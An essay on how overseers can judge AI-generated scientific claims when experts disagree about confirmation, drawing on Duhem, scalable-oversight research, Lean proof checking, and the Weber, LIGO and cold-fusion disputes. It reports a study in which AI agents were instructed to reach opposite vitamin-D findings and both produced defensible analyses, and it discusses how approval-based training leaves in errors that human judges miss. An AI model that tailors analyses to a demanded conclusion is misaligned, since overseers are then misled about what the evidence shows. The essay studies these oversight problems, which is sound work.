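# Verifying AI-generated scientific claims when experts disagree about what counts as confirmation

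## What does an overseer need to know when experts disagree about a test?

Verifying AI-generated science means deciding which claims from AI systems to accept as established. These systems now choose analyses, run them and write up the results as papers. The overseer is the person, panel or institution that must accept, reject or score the research. An overseer who does not know a field well would normally ask its experts. That works best when the experts share a standard of confirmation, but in many fields they do not. A standard of confirmation is a rule, stated or tacit, for which tests bear on a claim and what result would be enough to accept it.

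Suppose an AI agent analyses the health records of 200,000 people and reports that a common blood-pressure drug lowers the risk of dementia by 12 per cent. Two epidemiologists read the report, and neither finds an error in the code or the arithmetic. One accepts the finding because the sample is large, the analysis adjusts for age, income and other illnesses, and the confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) excludes zero. The other rejects it. She says that patients who get this drug tend to see a doctor often and differ from everyone else in ways that no record captures, so only a trial that assigned the drug at random would count as confirmation. If the overseer averaged their verdicts into "half confirmed", the result would match neither expert's view.

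### Four things to disagree about

Reviewers can disagree because they read the claim differently. "The drug lowers the risk of dementia" might mean that the drug prevents dementia, or only that people who take it develop dementia less often. If each reviewer judged a different meaning, both verdicts can be right, and rewriting the claim to specify one meaning ends the dispute.

Experts can disagree about whether the test was valid, meaning whether it could have shown the claim to be false if it were. The second epidemiologist makes this objection. Another million records would not change her mind, because they would all have the same bias.

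Experts can disagree about what the result of a test was. For example, a reviewer might rerun the analysis and get 3 per cent where the report has 12. This kind of dispute is the easiest to settle, because people with the data and the code can usually establish what a given analysis yields. It is harder to settle if they also disagree about which analysis was the right one to run.

Experts can also disagree about how much evidence is enough. Two people may both trust the analysis and agree that the result is 12 per cent, but one would act on a single good study and the other wants three. Some of that difference is legitimate, because a regulator approving a prescription has reason to require more evidence than a laboratory choosing what to test next.

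A vote to accept or reject doesn't show which of these applies, and real cases mix them. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two AI agents the same data from a large US health survey. They told one agent to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood are less depressed, and the other to find no link. Both agents could choose whom to include, what to adjust for and how to build the depression measure, as long as their choices were defensible. One reported that scores on a standard 27-point depression questionnaire were 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D (95% interval 0.023 to 0.068, p = 0.0006). The other reported a change of +0.0005 points per 1 nmol/L (interval −0.0050 to +0.0060, p = 0.855) and concluded there was no evidence of an association.

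On a common scale, the first agent's estimate is −0.0045 points per nmol/L, which lies just inside the second agent's interval, so the numbers barely conflict even though the findings look opposite. The conclusions do conflict, and much of that conflict comes from misreading "no evidence of an association" as "no association". The demonstration was small and the agents were instructed to reach a given answer, so it shows that such disagreements are easy to produce, but not how often they arise unprompted.

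### Why a failed prediction does not show what failed

Disputes about validity are stubborn for a reason that the French physicist Pierre Duhem set out in the early twentieth century. A hypothesis predicts nothing by itself. It yields a prediction only together with other assumptions, about the instruments, the surroundings and the background theory. Write H for the hypothesis, A₁ to Aₙ for the other assumptions and O for the predicted observation:

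(H and A₁ and … and Aₙ) → O

If O fails to appear, it follows only that at least one item in the bracket is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes Duhem on what the experiment leaves open: "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us."

Suppose a randomised trial of the blood-pressure drug finds no benefit. The drug may not work, but it is also possible that the patients stopped taking it, the trial ended before dementia had time to develop, or the memory test missed early cases. A defender of the drug can attribute the result to any of these other problems and keep the hypothesis.

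Scientists who kept a theory and blamed another assumption have sometimes been right and sometimes wrong. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and doubted the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit also failed to fit, and astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, which they named Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and general relativity later explained the orbit, so in that case the fault lay with Newton's theory. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's point from physics to all knowledge, arguing that a person could hold on to any belief by changing enough of the others. Philosophers call the result the Duhem–Quine problem.

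Underdetermination is easy to overstate. Laudan argues in *Demystifying Underdetermination* that the sweeping versions confuse what is logically possible with what is reasonable, since being able to rescue a hypothesis doesn't make it sensible to do so. Duhem also held this view, and trusted scientists' "good sense" to tell them when to give up. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that the cases of Neptune and Vulcan leave little hope that good sense can settle the matter, because the same strategy of positing an unseen planet succeeded in one case and failed in the other.

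Laudan's point still seems more useful to an overseer. It means that two expert verdicts need not deserve equal weight just because logic permits both. The overseer can ask the drug's defender which assumption failed, then look for separate evidence on it. Blood samples, for instance, would show whether the patients took their pills. This approach doesn't work when the only check on an assumption depends on the disputed result. The sociologist Harry Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress.

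### Scalable oversight, and crisp and fuzzy tasks

AI safety researchers have worked on a related problem called scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives two definitions of the term. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues defined it as the problem of making effective use of limited human oversight when training AI. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Here, the term means methods for supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check unaided, whether for lack of time or lack of skill. In debate, for example, AI systems argue for and against a claim, and a human judges the arguments.

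Neither definition covers an overseer who has time and can hire experts, but whose experts disagree. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, point out that existing methods assume such disagreement won't arise. These methods break a hard question into smaller ones and assume that a single human can judge each one clearly and correctly.

That assumption is safer for some tasks than for others. Bowkis and colleagues, following the AI researcher Jan Leike, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear evaluation criteria. People can verify success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good. Deciding what a paper implies and grading the dementia report are both fuzzy tasks.

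People do some fuzzy tasks very well, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus. That task is fuzzy on this definition because nobody can write down exactly what makes the answer correct. Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task "hard to supervise" only when human judgement on it is systematically flawed. Their example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light waves supposedly travelled. Physicists widely accepted it in the nineteenth century without good evidence, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905.

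Those physicists largely agreed with one another, so agreement is a poor sign that a task is easy to judge. An overseer who worries only when experts disagree will miss the worst cases. Whether extra judges help also depends on whether their mistakes are related. If people's mistakes about buses are unrelated, a vote among ten of them will cancel most of the mistakes. Ten believers in the aether would all have voted for the same wrong answer, because they shared an error. A shared error is one that several judges, tests or papers make because they rely on the same assumption, method or training. It can be found only by comparing their answer with one that somebody has reached in a different way.

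AI-generated research may be especially prone to errors of this sort. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training an AI by rewarding work that human judges approve of tends to leave in the mistakes those judges don't notice.

### What a proof checker settles

Unlike most scientists, mathematicians can settle a disagreement about a proof by having a computer check it. Lean, a programming language introduced in 2013, lets them write definitions, statements and proofs in a checkable form. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), by the language's chief architect, describes a small trusted kernel, the core of the program on whose correctness everything else depends, and proofs that people can export and check independently. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds. Preparing a proof for Lean used to be slow specialist work, but according to *Lean for the working mathematician*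 (Taylor, 2026), any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now do it for their own papers.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. The three withdrawn manuscripts came with no Lean code, though *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog for mathematicians who use Lean, reports that about 45 per cent of the 722 came with some.

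Once Lean has accepted a proof, nobody needs to argue about whether the test was valid, how it came out or whether one proof is enough. People can still disagree about what the claim says, because Lean checks the proof of whatever statement it receives. Xena gives the example of a line of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 makes the statement false. This mistake does little harm, because Lean won't accept a proof of a false statement. A mistake that made the statement easier to prove than the author intended would be worse, because Lean would then certify the wrong theorem.

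An expert can usually compare the formal statement with the intended one quickly, but not always. The company Axiom has a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem known for its long proof, and the formal statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena blogger had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of these definitions, and wrote that the best evidence they are right is that the proof goes through.

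Sometimes the Lean code also doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Xena found this in around 38 (13 per cent) of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with code. One of those papers announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves Corollary 5.4 instead. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main theorem in these cases, but an overseer who marked the papers "checked in Lean" would have been wrong about what had been checked.

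Lean also can't show whether a result matters. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) report in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that mathematicians' reactions to the release ranged from excitement to frustration, and they worry that a rush to formalise everything could do lasting damage. More than half the manuscripts came without code, so human graders have to check their proofs.

### Why other sciences have no such checker

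Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, rank the signals that can verify an AI system's work. Proof assistants such as Lean rank highest, followed by executable tests and physical measurements. Human judgement is near the bottom, and the opinion of another model is lower still. The signals at the top of the ranking can't verify most claims about drugs, diets or economies because, as Duhem argued, the link from data to claim depends on assumptions that the data cannot confirm.

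Fa and Culjak explain the difference by looking at how agents work. An agent writing software runs its program, sees it fail a test and discards it, so each round leaves fewer candidates. An agent analysing a fixed dataset can also go through many rounds, changing the sample or the statistical model, but no round produces a new observation, and the number of plausible explanations tends to grow. Only a new experiment can reduce that number, and it must be designed so that rival explanations predict different results. Fa and Culjak therefore want agents to use their cheap labour to try to refute their own claims. That would help, but an attempted refutation is also a test, and reviewers can dispute its validity.

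More openness would also help, up to a point. Ding and colleagues examined 24 autonomous research systems and found that 83 per cent released their code, but only 38 per cent released the random seeds or execution records that a reviewer needs to repeat a run. Full disclosure would settle what the results were, but the two epidemiologists did not disagree about the results.

Science has mostly come through such disagreements over the centuries because later work exposed earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues note that this correction works well where hypotheses are easy to test, as in physics, and less well in fields such as psychology. It also takes time, and AI systems now produce claims so quickly that there is little time for it. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems.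 Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most of the results took an average of about three hours of computing at the level of a consumer subscription. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers long before the output exceeds what experts can understand. In leading open-source AI projects, they already find more code and fewer human review comments per line.

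If an overseer applies one standard of confirmation to every claim, any fault in that standard will put the same mistake into every grade, although using a single standard would avoid many arguments. Bowkis and colleagues illustrate the danger with ten papers that support the same conclusion and rest on the same unexamined assumption. Anyone who counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident, even if each paper's own uncertainty estimate is careful.

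## How did physicists reject one detection of gravitational waves and accept another?

Gravitational waves are travelling distortions of space that, according to Einstein's general theory of relativity, arise when massive bodies accelerate. In 1969 Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, announced that he had detected them, but by about 1975 almost no other physicist believed him. In February 2016 the LIGO collaboration announced a detection it had made five months earlier, and hardly anyone doubted it. Neither Weber nor LIGO could test a detector on a known gravitational wave, because physicists had not yet accepted any detection. An overseer has the same difficulty with any result that is the first of its kind, so it helps to know whether physicists had good reasons to treat the two claims differently.

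### Weber's bars

Weber's detector was an aluminium cylinder weighing about a ton and a half, fitted with crystals that turn vibrations into a voltage. A passing wave would briefly squeeze and stretch the bar and leave it ringing at its natural frequency, about 1,660 cycles a second. Heat also makes the bar ring, and a slammed door can too. A jump in the voltage looks much the same whatever caused it.

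To tell waves from noise, Weber ran one bar in Maryland and another at the Argonne laboratory near Chicago, about 1,000 kilometres away. He set a threshold for each and counted a coincidence when both outputs crossed their thresholds at the same time. He estimated how many coincidences were due to chance by shifting one record in time, so that no wave could appear in both at once, and counting again. He attributed any excess in the unshifted records to gravitational waves. The review *Initial detectors and their development* gives his rate as about one event a day.

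That was about a thousand times as many as general relativity led physicists to expect, according to the philosopher and historian of physics Allan Franklin in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (2010). Levine and Garwin (1975), in *Electronics for the IBM Gravity Wave Detector*, explained that if the pulses came from within our Galaxy, each one meant that a large fraction of a Sun's mass had turned into gravitational waves. At a few pulses a day, the Galaxy would have lost much of its mass within a hundred million years, but other evidence puts its age at around ten billion years.

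Physicists took Weber seriously partly because his events seemed to follow a 24-hour cycle that matched the direction of the Galaxy's centre. James Levine of IBM later said this pattern was the main reason he and others decided to build detectors. Franklin points out that it should have worried them, because the Earth doesn't block gravitational waves, so a source at the Galaxy's centre should produce a 12-hour cycle. The 24-hour pattern later disappeared.

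### The detectors that found nothing

In October 1973, Physics Today's *No gravity‐wave confirmation by the new experiments* reported that Levine and his IBM colleague Richard Garwin had seen no signals in 18 days of data, and Anthony Tyson at Bell Labs had seen none in three months. Groups in Germany, Britain and Russia also failed to confirm Weber's results. Franklin counts six experiments that looked for Weber's waves and didn't find them.

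A detector's failure to find a signal is informative only if the detector would have picked up a real one. Levine and Garwin used a single bar of 480 kilograms, which could never have confirmed a wave, because a local disturbance might explain any one pulse. It could still count against Weber's claim, because strong pulses arriving every day would have to show up in it. To check this, they put a charged plate near the end of the bar and gave the bar electrical kicks of known energy. This is instrument calibration, which means testing an apparatus on a known signal to see whether it could have detected the disputed one. They applied 100 kicks at random times, and their usual search program, which was not given the times, found 98 of the kicks.

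They also knew what pure noise should look like. In a bar disturbed only by heat and its own electronics, the number of pulses of energy E falls off as

N(E) ∝ exp(−E/kTₑ)

where k is Boltzmann's constant and Tₑ is an effective temperature, here 18.5 kelvin. Real waves would add high-energy pulses above this curve. In 27 days of data from December 1973, Levine and Garwin found one.

They put much of their effort into catching their own mistakes. They tested the search program on artificial data generated by separate programs. They also disconnected the bar, fed the recorder from a signal generator for several days, and found about one large false pulse a day, which a less careful group might have published. They traced these pulses to a design flaw in the electronics.

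Weber's reply to Garwin appeared in Physics Today in December 1974 under the heading *Detection of gravity waves challenged*. He wrote that the two IBM bars seemed to be the least sensitive of nine in operation, and that the real issue was whether physicists should trust Garwin's negative result more than Maryland's positive ones. He had a point about sensitivity, since the 100 test kicks were poor evidence about weaker pulses. The kicks were about ten times as energetic as the pulses Levine assumed when he simulated Weber's 1973 data.

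### The experimenter's regress

Harry Collins made Weber's question into a general argument. To find out whether detectable waves are reaching the Earth, a physicist has to build a good detector and look. She can test the detector by checking whether it gives the correct result, which is a series of detections if the waves are there and no detections if they aren't. But she built the detector to find out which of these is correct, so she can't tell from its results whether it is good.

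Repeating the experiment doesn't break the circle. Collins (2018) argues in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* that experimenting is a skill that depends partly on unwritten knowledge, so a careful copy of a working detector can fail for reasons its builder never notices. Usually there is some independent sign that a copy works. Collins's example is a type of gas laser that physicists found very hard to copy. Everyone agreed that a working one could vaporise concrete, so nobody had to argue about whose laser worked. In 1972, physicists had no such sign for gravitational-wave detectors.

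Collins's evidence came mostly from interviews with the physicists, eight in 1972 and 14 afterwards, as he recalls in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016). In print the dispute looked like Weber against everyone else, but in conversation Weber's critics also criticised one another. Other practitioners found fault with five of the six experiments that had failed to confirm his results. In *Son of Seven Sexes* (1981), Collins describes the results of these experiments as ambivalent to the people who had obtained them. A physicist who saw nothing might conclude that there were no waves, or that he lacked the skill to find them. Kinzel, in *Pluralism in Historiography*, quotes Collins's conclusion that the negative evidence "did not have to add up so decisively."

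On this account, Garwin's role was decisive. David Douglass of the University of Rochester, who had also built a bar, told Inside Science about a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June 1974. Douglass had already found an error in Weber's analysis, but Weber had not retracted his claim. Garwin offered to sit down if either Weber or Douglass would stand up and admit to being wrong. Neither did, so Garwin gave his talk. In a letter in Physics Today that December, he repeated the talk's conclusion that Weber's group had published "no credible evidence at all." According to Collins, Garwin was the first to say this in print without hedging, and others then began to do the same. Physicists who had found nothing could now attribute the disagreement to Weber's experiment instead of doubting their own.

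### Franklin's reply

Franklin worked mainly from the published papers and concluded that physicists had rejected Weber for good reasons, and would have done so without Garwin's campaign. He notes that Garwin's experiment takes up about a quarter of a page in the 56-page printed panel discussion from a 1974 conference in Tel Aviv. That is weak evidence about Garwin's influence, since people may have spoken differently outside the panel. Franklin's main argument concerns the faults in Weber's analysis.

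Douglass had found an error in Weber's program, which divided the data into records of 1,000 time slots, each a tenth of a second long. If the first bar crossed its threshold in the first or last slot of a record, the program counted this as coinciding with the second bar's next crossing, whenever that came. On one four-day tape, this error produced nearly all the "real" coincidences. Weber's group corrected it within a week of hearing from Douglass. Weber replied in Physics Today that two other laboratories had made larger errors with the same tape, that all the groups reached reasonable agreement after 14 months, and that about eight events a day remained after the corrections.

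Weber had also reported an excess of coincidences between his bar and Douglass's in Rochester, 2.6 standard deviations above chance. His group had assumed that the two records used the same clock, but one was in Eastern Daylight Time and the other in Greenwich Mean Time, so the "coincidences" were four hours apart. Weber later corrected the times and reported an even larger excess, but his method had already found a signal where no wave could have produced one. Luck alone yields an excess of 2.6 standard deviations less than once in a hundred tries, so it could explain the first result if he had made many tries.

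Critics complained about thresholds because choosing them to maximize coincidences can produce a false detection. Levine demonstrated this with two streams of random numbers, which he divided into 40 segments. He tried three thresholds for each stream and, for each segment, kept whichever of the nine combinations produced the most coincidences. He got 258 more than the 1,811 expected by chance. With a standard deviation of 42, that was a "six-standard-deviation" discovery, even though the data contained no signal.

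The simulation showed how choosing thresholds could affect the results, but it did not show that Weber had done this. A physicist told Collins in an interview that Weber had tried dozens of settings until a peak appeared, but Franklin and Collins note in *Two Kinds of Case Study and a New Agreement* (2016) that the physicist had not seen this himself. Weber denied it. In 1976 he and his collaborators published results for a range of thresholds, with an excess of between 2.1 and more than 4 standard deviations at every one. Nobody published a rebuttal. Franklin suggests that the only way to check might have been for another physicist to reanalyse Weber's data. By then physicists had stopped paying attention to Weber, which fits Collins's account of how the dispute ended better than Franklin's.

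The programming error and the clock mistake are still strong evidence despite the regress, because physicists could establish both without knowing whether gravitational waves exist. The faulty program would have produced false coincidences either way. But the errors only removed Weber's grounds for his claim. To show that waves of the strength he reported weren't reaching the Earth, physicists needed the null results, and the regress does apply to those.

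### Did the null results share an error?

Collins and Franklin draw opposite conclusions from the differences among the six experiments. Collins argues that each had a flaw that a defender of Weber could point to. Franklin replies that the detectors differed from one another, so all their flaws would have had to hide the same signal. Franklin's argument is stronger unless the six experiments shared an error.

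Weber's critics preferred a "linear" method of analysis, which tracked changes in both the size and the timing of the bar's vibration. His own "nonlinear" method used only the vibration's energy. Weber admitted that the linear method was better at finding short pulses, so he concluded that the real waves must be longer than his critics assumed. If he was right, relying on the linear method might have caused them all to miss the waves.

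The critics ran Weber's method on their own data and still found nothing. Ronald Drever, who worked in Britain, searched for longer pulses without success. He also tested Weber's suggestion that energy stored in the metal might amplify a weak wave. For two months Drever's group fed its bar pulses too weak to register without amplification, and none registered. A group in Munich made its experiment as similar to Weber's as possible and analyzed the data with both a linear method and a close approximation of Weber's. Franklin quotes the group's report that the results "do not give the slightest hint" of a common influence on both detectors. The Munich report came out only in 1978, after most physicists had made up their minds, but Drever had published the amplification test in 1973. Together these tests answer the shared-error objection better than a seventh null result would have.

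### The kick as a stand-in for a wave

Franklin gives calibration great weight. The critics could detect test pulses of known energy with their own method, but neither they nor Weber could detect them with his. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which presents Franklin's side of the debate, treats this as one of the main reasons the critics' results were more credible.

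Collins answers that the test pulse was only a stand-in for a gravitational wave. An electrical kick pushes on one end of the bar, whereas a gravitational wave acts on the whole bar. Physicists had to judge that the bar would respond to both in the same way, and in his notes to *Changing Order* (1985), Collins remarks that Weber could have held out longer by refusing to accept this. Weber eventually did refuse, publishing a theory in 1984 on which bars were far more sensitive to gravitational waves than anyone had thought. In an interview on Cardiff University's *Webquote* page, he told Collins that "the most important calibration hasn't been done." That calibration would need a pulsed source 30 or 40 feet in size that acted on the whole bar.

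Franklin replies in *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that the gravitational-wave case is not at all typical of physics experiments. That concedes some of Collins's point, since an overseer most needs help when a new kind of detector is looking for a new phenomenon. But rejecting Weber's claim was reasonable. His critics relied on ordinary mechanics, which physicists had tested in countless other ways, while Weber needed new physics that would make his bar about a million times more sensitive. Laudan's distinction between what is logically possible and what is reasonable applies here, because Weber could reject the calibration without contradicting himself, but only by adopting a much less plausible theory.

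### What Collins and Franklin now agree on

Franklin and Collins spent years insulting each other in print and later wrote a paper together. They now agree that the acceptance of scientific results has a social component, and say they no longer disagree on any deep principle about knowledge. Collins has denied ever arguing that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication is impossible. They still disagree about method. Collins trusts interviews to reveal doubts that papers leave out, while Franklin considers the published record more reliable. They also disagree about the motives of the people involved and about whether the evidence would have been enough without Garwin.

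Almassi offers a way to combine their accounts in *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves*. The experiments alone may not have settled the dispute, but physicists also had evidence about whom to trust. Someone who had never examined Weber's tapes could reasonably trust him less after learning about the clocks. An overseer can also use such evidence, provided it concerns how a group works and not merely its reputation.

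### How LIGO estimated the chance of a false alarm

LIGO's detectors are in Hanford, Washington, and Livingston, Louisiana, about 3,000 kilometres apart. Each sends laser light down two perpendicular arms four kilometres long, where mirrors reflect it back, and then recombines the beams. A gravitational wave stretches one arm while it shrinks the other, which changes how the beams combine. On 14 September 2015 the difference in length peaked at about one part in 10²¹, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres over the length of an arm, roughly a four-hundredth of the width of a proton.

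The signal appeared at Livingston about seven milliseconds before it appeared at Hanford. A wave moving at the speed of light takes at most ten milliseconds to travel between the two detectors, so a gravitational wave could have caused the delay. According to a review essay in Inference, the signal rose in frequency from 35 to 250 cycles a second over 0.2 seconds. General relativity predicts this pattern for two black holes of 36 and 29 times the Sun's mass spiralling into each other.

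To estimate how often noise would produce such an event, the collaboration used the same basic idea as Weber. It shifted one detector's record against the other's in steps of a tenth of a second, too long for a real wave to line up in both, and searched each shifted pair for coincidences. Sixteen days of data allow about 14 million such shifts, which together gave about 608,000 years of artificial data with no real coincidences. None of the accidental matches was as strong as the September signal. Because the search had sorted its candidates into three classes, and a false alarm could occur in any of them, the collaboration divided by three and reported a rate of less than one in 203,000 years. The probability of such a false alarm in 16 days of observation is therefore below 2 in 10 million, which corresponds to more than 5.1 standard deviations.

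Physicists usually want five standard deviations before they announce a discovery, a convention LIGO took from particle physics. In the 1960s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, particle physicists accepted three. They raised the requirement to four when someone pointed out that they plotted so many graphs each year that a few would reach three by chance. Levine made the same objection to Weber's thresholds. Such a standard is a choice, but it does protect against chance results from repeated attempts if people set it before they see the result and count all the attempts.

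### The false signal of 2010

LIGO's members had already practised deciding whether a signal was real. In September 2010 a small team secretly moved the detectors' mirrors as a passing wave would. The search programs flagged the event within minutes. It appeared to come from near the constellation Canis Major, so the collaboration called it the Big Dog. Members spent about six months analysing it, estimated that noise would produce such an event once in 7,000 years, and prepared a paper. In March 2011 the leaders opened a sealed envelope and revealed that the signal was false.

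This tested the detectors and also showed that the people and programs together could find a signal, argue about it and agree to announce it. It could not show how often they would accept noise as a signal. They needed the time shifts for that. Overseers can likewise plant known answers in AI-generated work to test the whole checking process, but this cannot show how often the process would accept a false claim.

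Collins followed the analysis and found that even a planted signal did not settle the argument by itself. He writes that the result depended on assumptions and routine procedures that no calculation could prove correct, so members had to agree on what the data meant. An earlier planted signal, the Equinox Event of 2007, had been too weak for the collaboration to claim a detection. Collins (2011) was surprised by how many contradictory views members expressed when they discussed it afterwards, even though they knew by then what had happened.

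In 2015 many members of the collaboration first suspected a false alarm or another secret test. Its leaders confirmed that nobody had planted a signal. Collins, who was reading its emails, heard about the event on a Monday evening and assumed it was a false alarm. By Thursday morning he believed it was real.

### The Copenhagen challenge

LIGO's estimate assumes that noise in one detector is unrelated to noise in the other. If a disturbance such as a power-grid surge affected both at once, the coincidence would disappear when the collaboration shifted one record in time against the other, just as it would for a real wave, and the estimated rate of false alarms would be too low. LIGO keeps seismometers, microphones and magnetometers at both sites to detect such disturbances, and its members found none that could explain the signal.

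In 2017 James Creswell, Sebastian von Hausegger, Andrew Jackson, Hao Liu and Pavel Naselsky of the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen questioned this assumption. They subtracted the predicted wave from each detector's record in LIGO's public data, which should have left only unrelated noise. But they found that the two remainders resembled each other, most strongly when they shifted one by about seven milliseconds, the same delay as in the signal. Either they had not removed the whole signal or the detectors shared some noise. Shared noise would make the figure of 5.1 standard deviations unreliable.

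Ian Harry, a member of LIGO, replied within days that part of the effect came from how the group had processed the data. Its method of splitting the data into frequencies treats the end of a recording as if it joined the beginning. Unless the analyst first fades out both ends, the mismatch between them can make unrelated frequencies appear connected. Harry also repeated the subtraction and did not find the correlation. It later emerged that the Copenhagen group had subtracted a wave taken from a published figure. LIGO had prepared the figure as an illustration, and the wave in it was not the best fit to the data. In 2019 Alex Nielsen and three colleagues subtracted the best-fitting wave and found no statistically significant correlation in what was left.

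Jackson, Liu and Naselsky disputed this conclusion in the same year. Few other physicists now treat the matter as open, so the field has reached closure, which a research community can reach without everyone agreeing. The Copenhagen group's objection was still useful because it identified an error that both detectors could have shared. Other people could test the objection directly because LIGO had released its data, whereas Weber had sent out copies of one tape.

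### Did LIGO escape the regress?

Although physicists rejected Weber's detection and accepted LIGO's, both Weber and LIGO compared distant detectors, estimated chance coincidences by shifting one detector's record in time against the other's, and needed a threshold. LIGO also relied on the kind of substitute for a gravitational wave that Collins said Weber could have rejected. It calibrates its detectors by pushing on the mirrors with laser light, and the team that created the Big Dog also moved mirrors. A determined sceptic could have objected that nobody had shown that a push on a mirror has the same effect as a gravitational wave.

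Almost nobody made that objection in 2015, because physicists already agreed on the calibration, the use of time shifts and a threshold of five standard deviations. To that extent, Collins is right that prior agreement settled the question. He goes further by refusing to explain the lack of mainstream doubt with "because it was real," since that answer would end the enquiry into how scientists came to believe in the detection. He expects physicists to judge future detectors by whether they find waves, now that everyone accepts that the waves exist.

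Physicists also accepted LIGO's detection more readily because the signal had the shape that general relativity predicted, while Weber's events were a thousand times more frequent than they expected. Asking Weber for more evidence was reasonable, but the same habit would make physicists slow to accept a true result that contradicted their theory.

Stronger evidence came on 17 August 2017. LIGO and Virgo, a detector in Italy, recorded waves from two neutron stars, the dense remains of dead stars, as they spiralled together. A satellite registered a burst of gamma rays 1.7 seconds after the waves ended. Telescopes then searched the patch of sky that the wave detectors had indicated and found a new, fading source of light in a galaxy there. People who knew nothing about LIGO's mirrors or noise could now see that something had happened at the time and in the region its detectors had indicated,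 just as vaporised concrete had let people see that the gas laser worked. I think that prior agreement led physicists to accept the claim in 2015, and that LIGO escaped the regress two years later.

However, outside evidence helps only if people agree on how to interpret it. When astronomers saw a star explode in a neighbouring galaxy in 1987, Weber and a group in Rome reported that their room-temperature bars had registered pulses from it. Weber considered this an impressive confirmation of his 1984 theory. The physicist Bernard Schutz told Collins, in an interview on Cardiff University's page, that colleagues distrusted the statistics and that the energy required was "outrageous." Schutz helped to publish a critique, which he said he and his colleagues saw as helpful to the case for funding LIGO. They therefore had an interest in rejecting Weber's claim, which was a reason to check their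 arguments carefully but did not make those arguments wrong. The gamma-ray burst of 2017 did not need to be defended in this way, because the satellite's software had detected it automatically before anyone knew that LIGO had detected anything.

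## Was cold fusion settled by the evidence?

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a University of Utah press conference that they had produced nuclear fusion on a tabletop. Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as happens in the Sun. Nuclei repel one another, so physicists expected fusion to need temperatures of millions of degrees, but Fleischmann and Pons had used an electrochemical cell near room temperature. Most scientists had good reasons to doubt the claim, but they rejected it within months, before anyone had properly tested all of it.

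### Heat without radiation

Fleischmann and Pons passed a current through heavy water, in which the hydrogen is deuterium, a form with a neutron as well as a proton in its nucleus. The current split the water and drove deuterium into the negative electrode, or cathode. This was made of palladium, a metal that soaks up hydrogen. Their main evidence was heat. To look for unexplained heat, a chemist measures the power leaving the cell and subtracts what ought to be leaving:

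P(excess) = P(out) − (IV − P(gas))

Here I is the current and V the voltage, so IV is the electrical power supplied. P(gas) is the part of that power that splits the water and leaves with the gas. If some of the gas recombines inside the cell, that energy returns as heat, and an experimenter who assumes that all the gas escaped will calculate excess heat that isn't real. Fleischmann and Pons reported more heat than the current and any known chemical reaction could supply, and concluded that the source was nuclear.

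The two chemists also reported neutrons and gamma rays, which would have been more direct signs of fusion. Hydrogen in water emits gamma rays of 2.2 million electronvolts (MeV) when it captures neutrons. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Fusion Runs Hot and Cold*, the reported peak moved from about 2.5 MeV to 2.2 MeV, and scientists at MIT criticised it. In *Gatekeeping*, Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026) defend cold fusion research, which two of them conduct, but they too call the gamma-ray evidence a blunder.

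Two deuterium nuclei can fuse in three ways, producing helium-3 and a neutron, with 3.27 MeV of energy; tritium and a proton, with 4.03 MeV; or helium-4 and a gamma ray, with 23.9 MeV (Greco, 2021, *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports*). In known fusion, the first two reactions happen about equally often, and the third happens about once in ten million times. At those rates, one watt of fusion heat would come with roughly 850 billion neutrons a second, far more than Fleischmann and Pons had detected.

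Both sides then argued by elimination. The two chemists trusted their heat measurements, ruled out a chemical source and inferred an unknown nuclear process. Most physicists inferred that something was wrong with the heat measurements, because they trusted what they knew about fusion. As Duhem's argument implies, the conflict alone couldn't show which assumption was false. The physicists had the better case because their assumption rested on decades of experiments by many groups.

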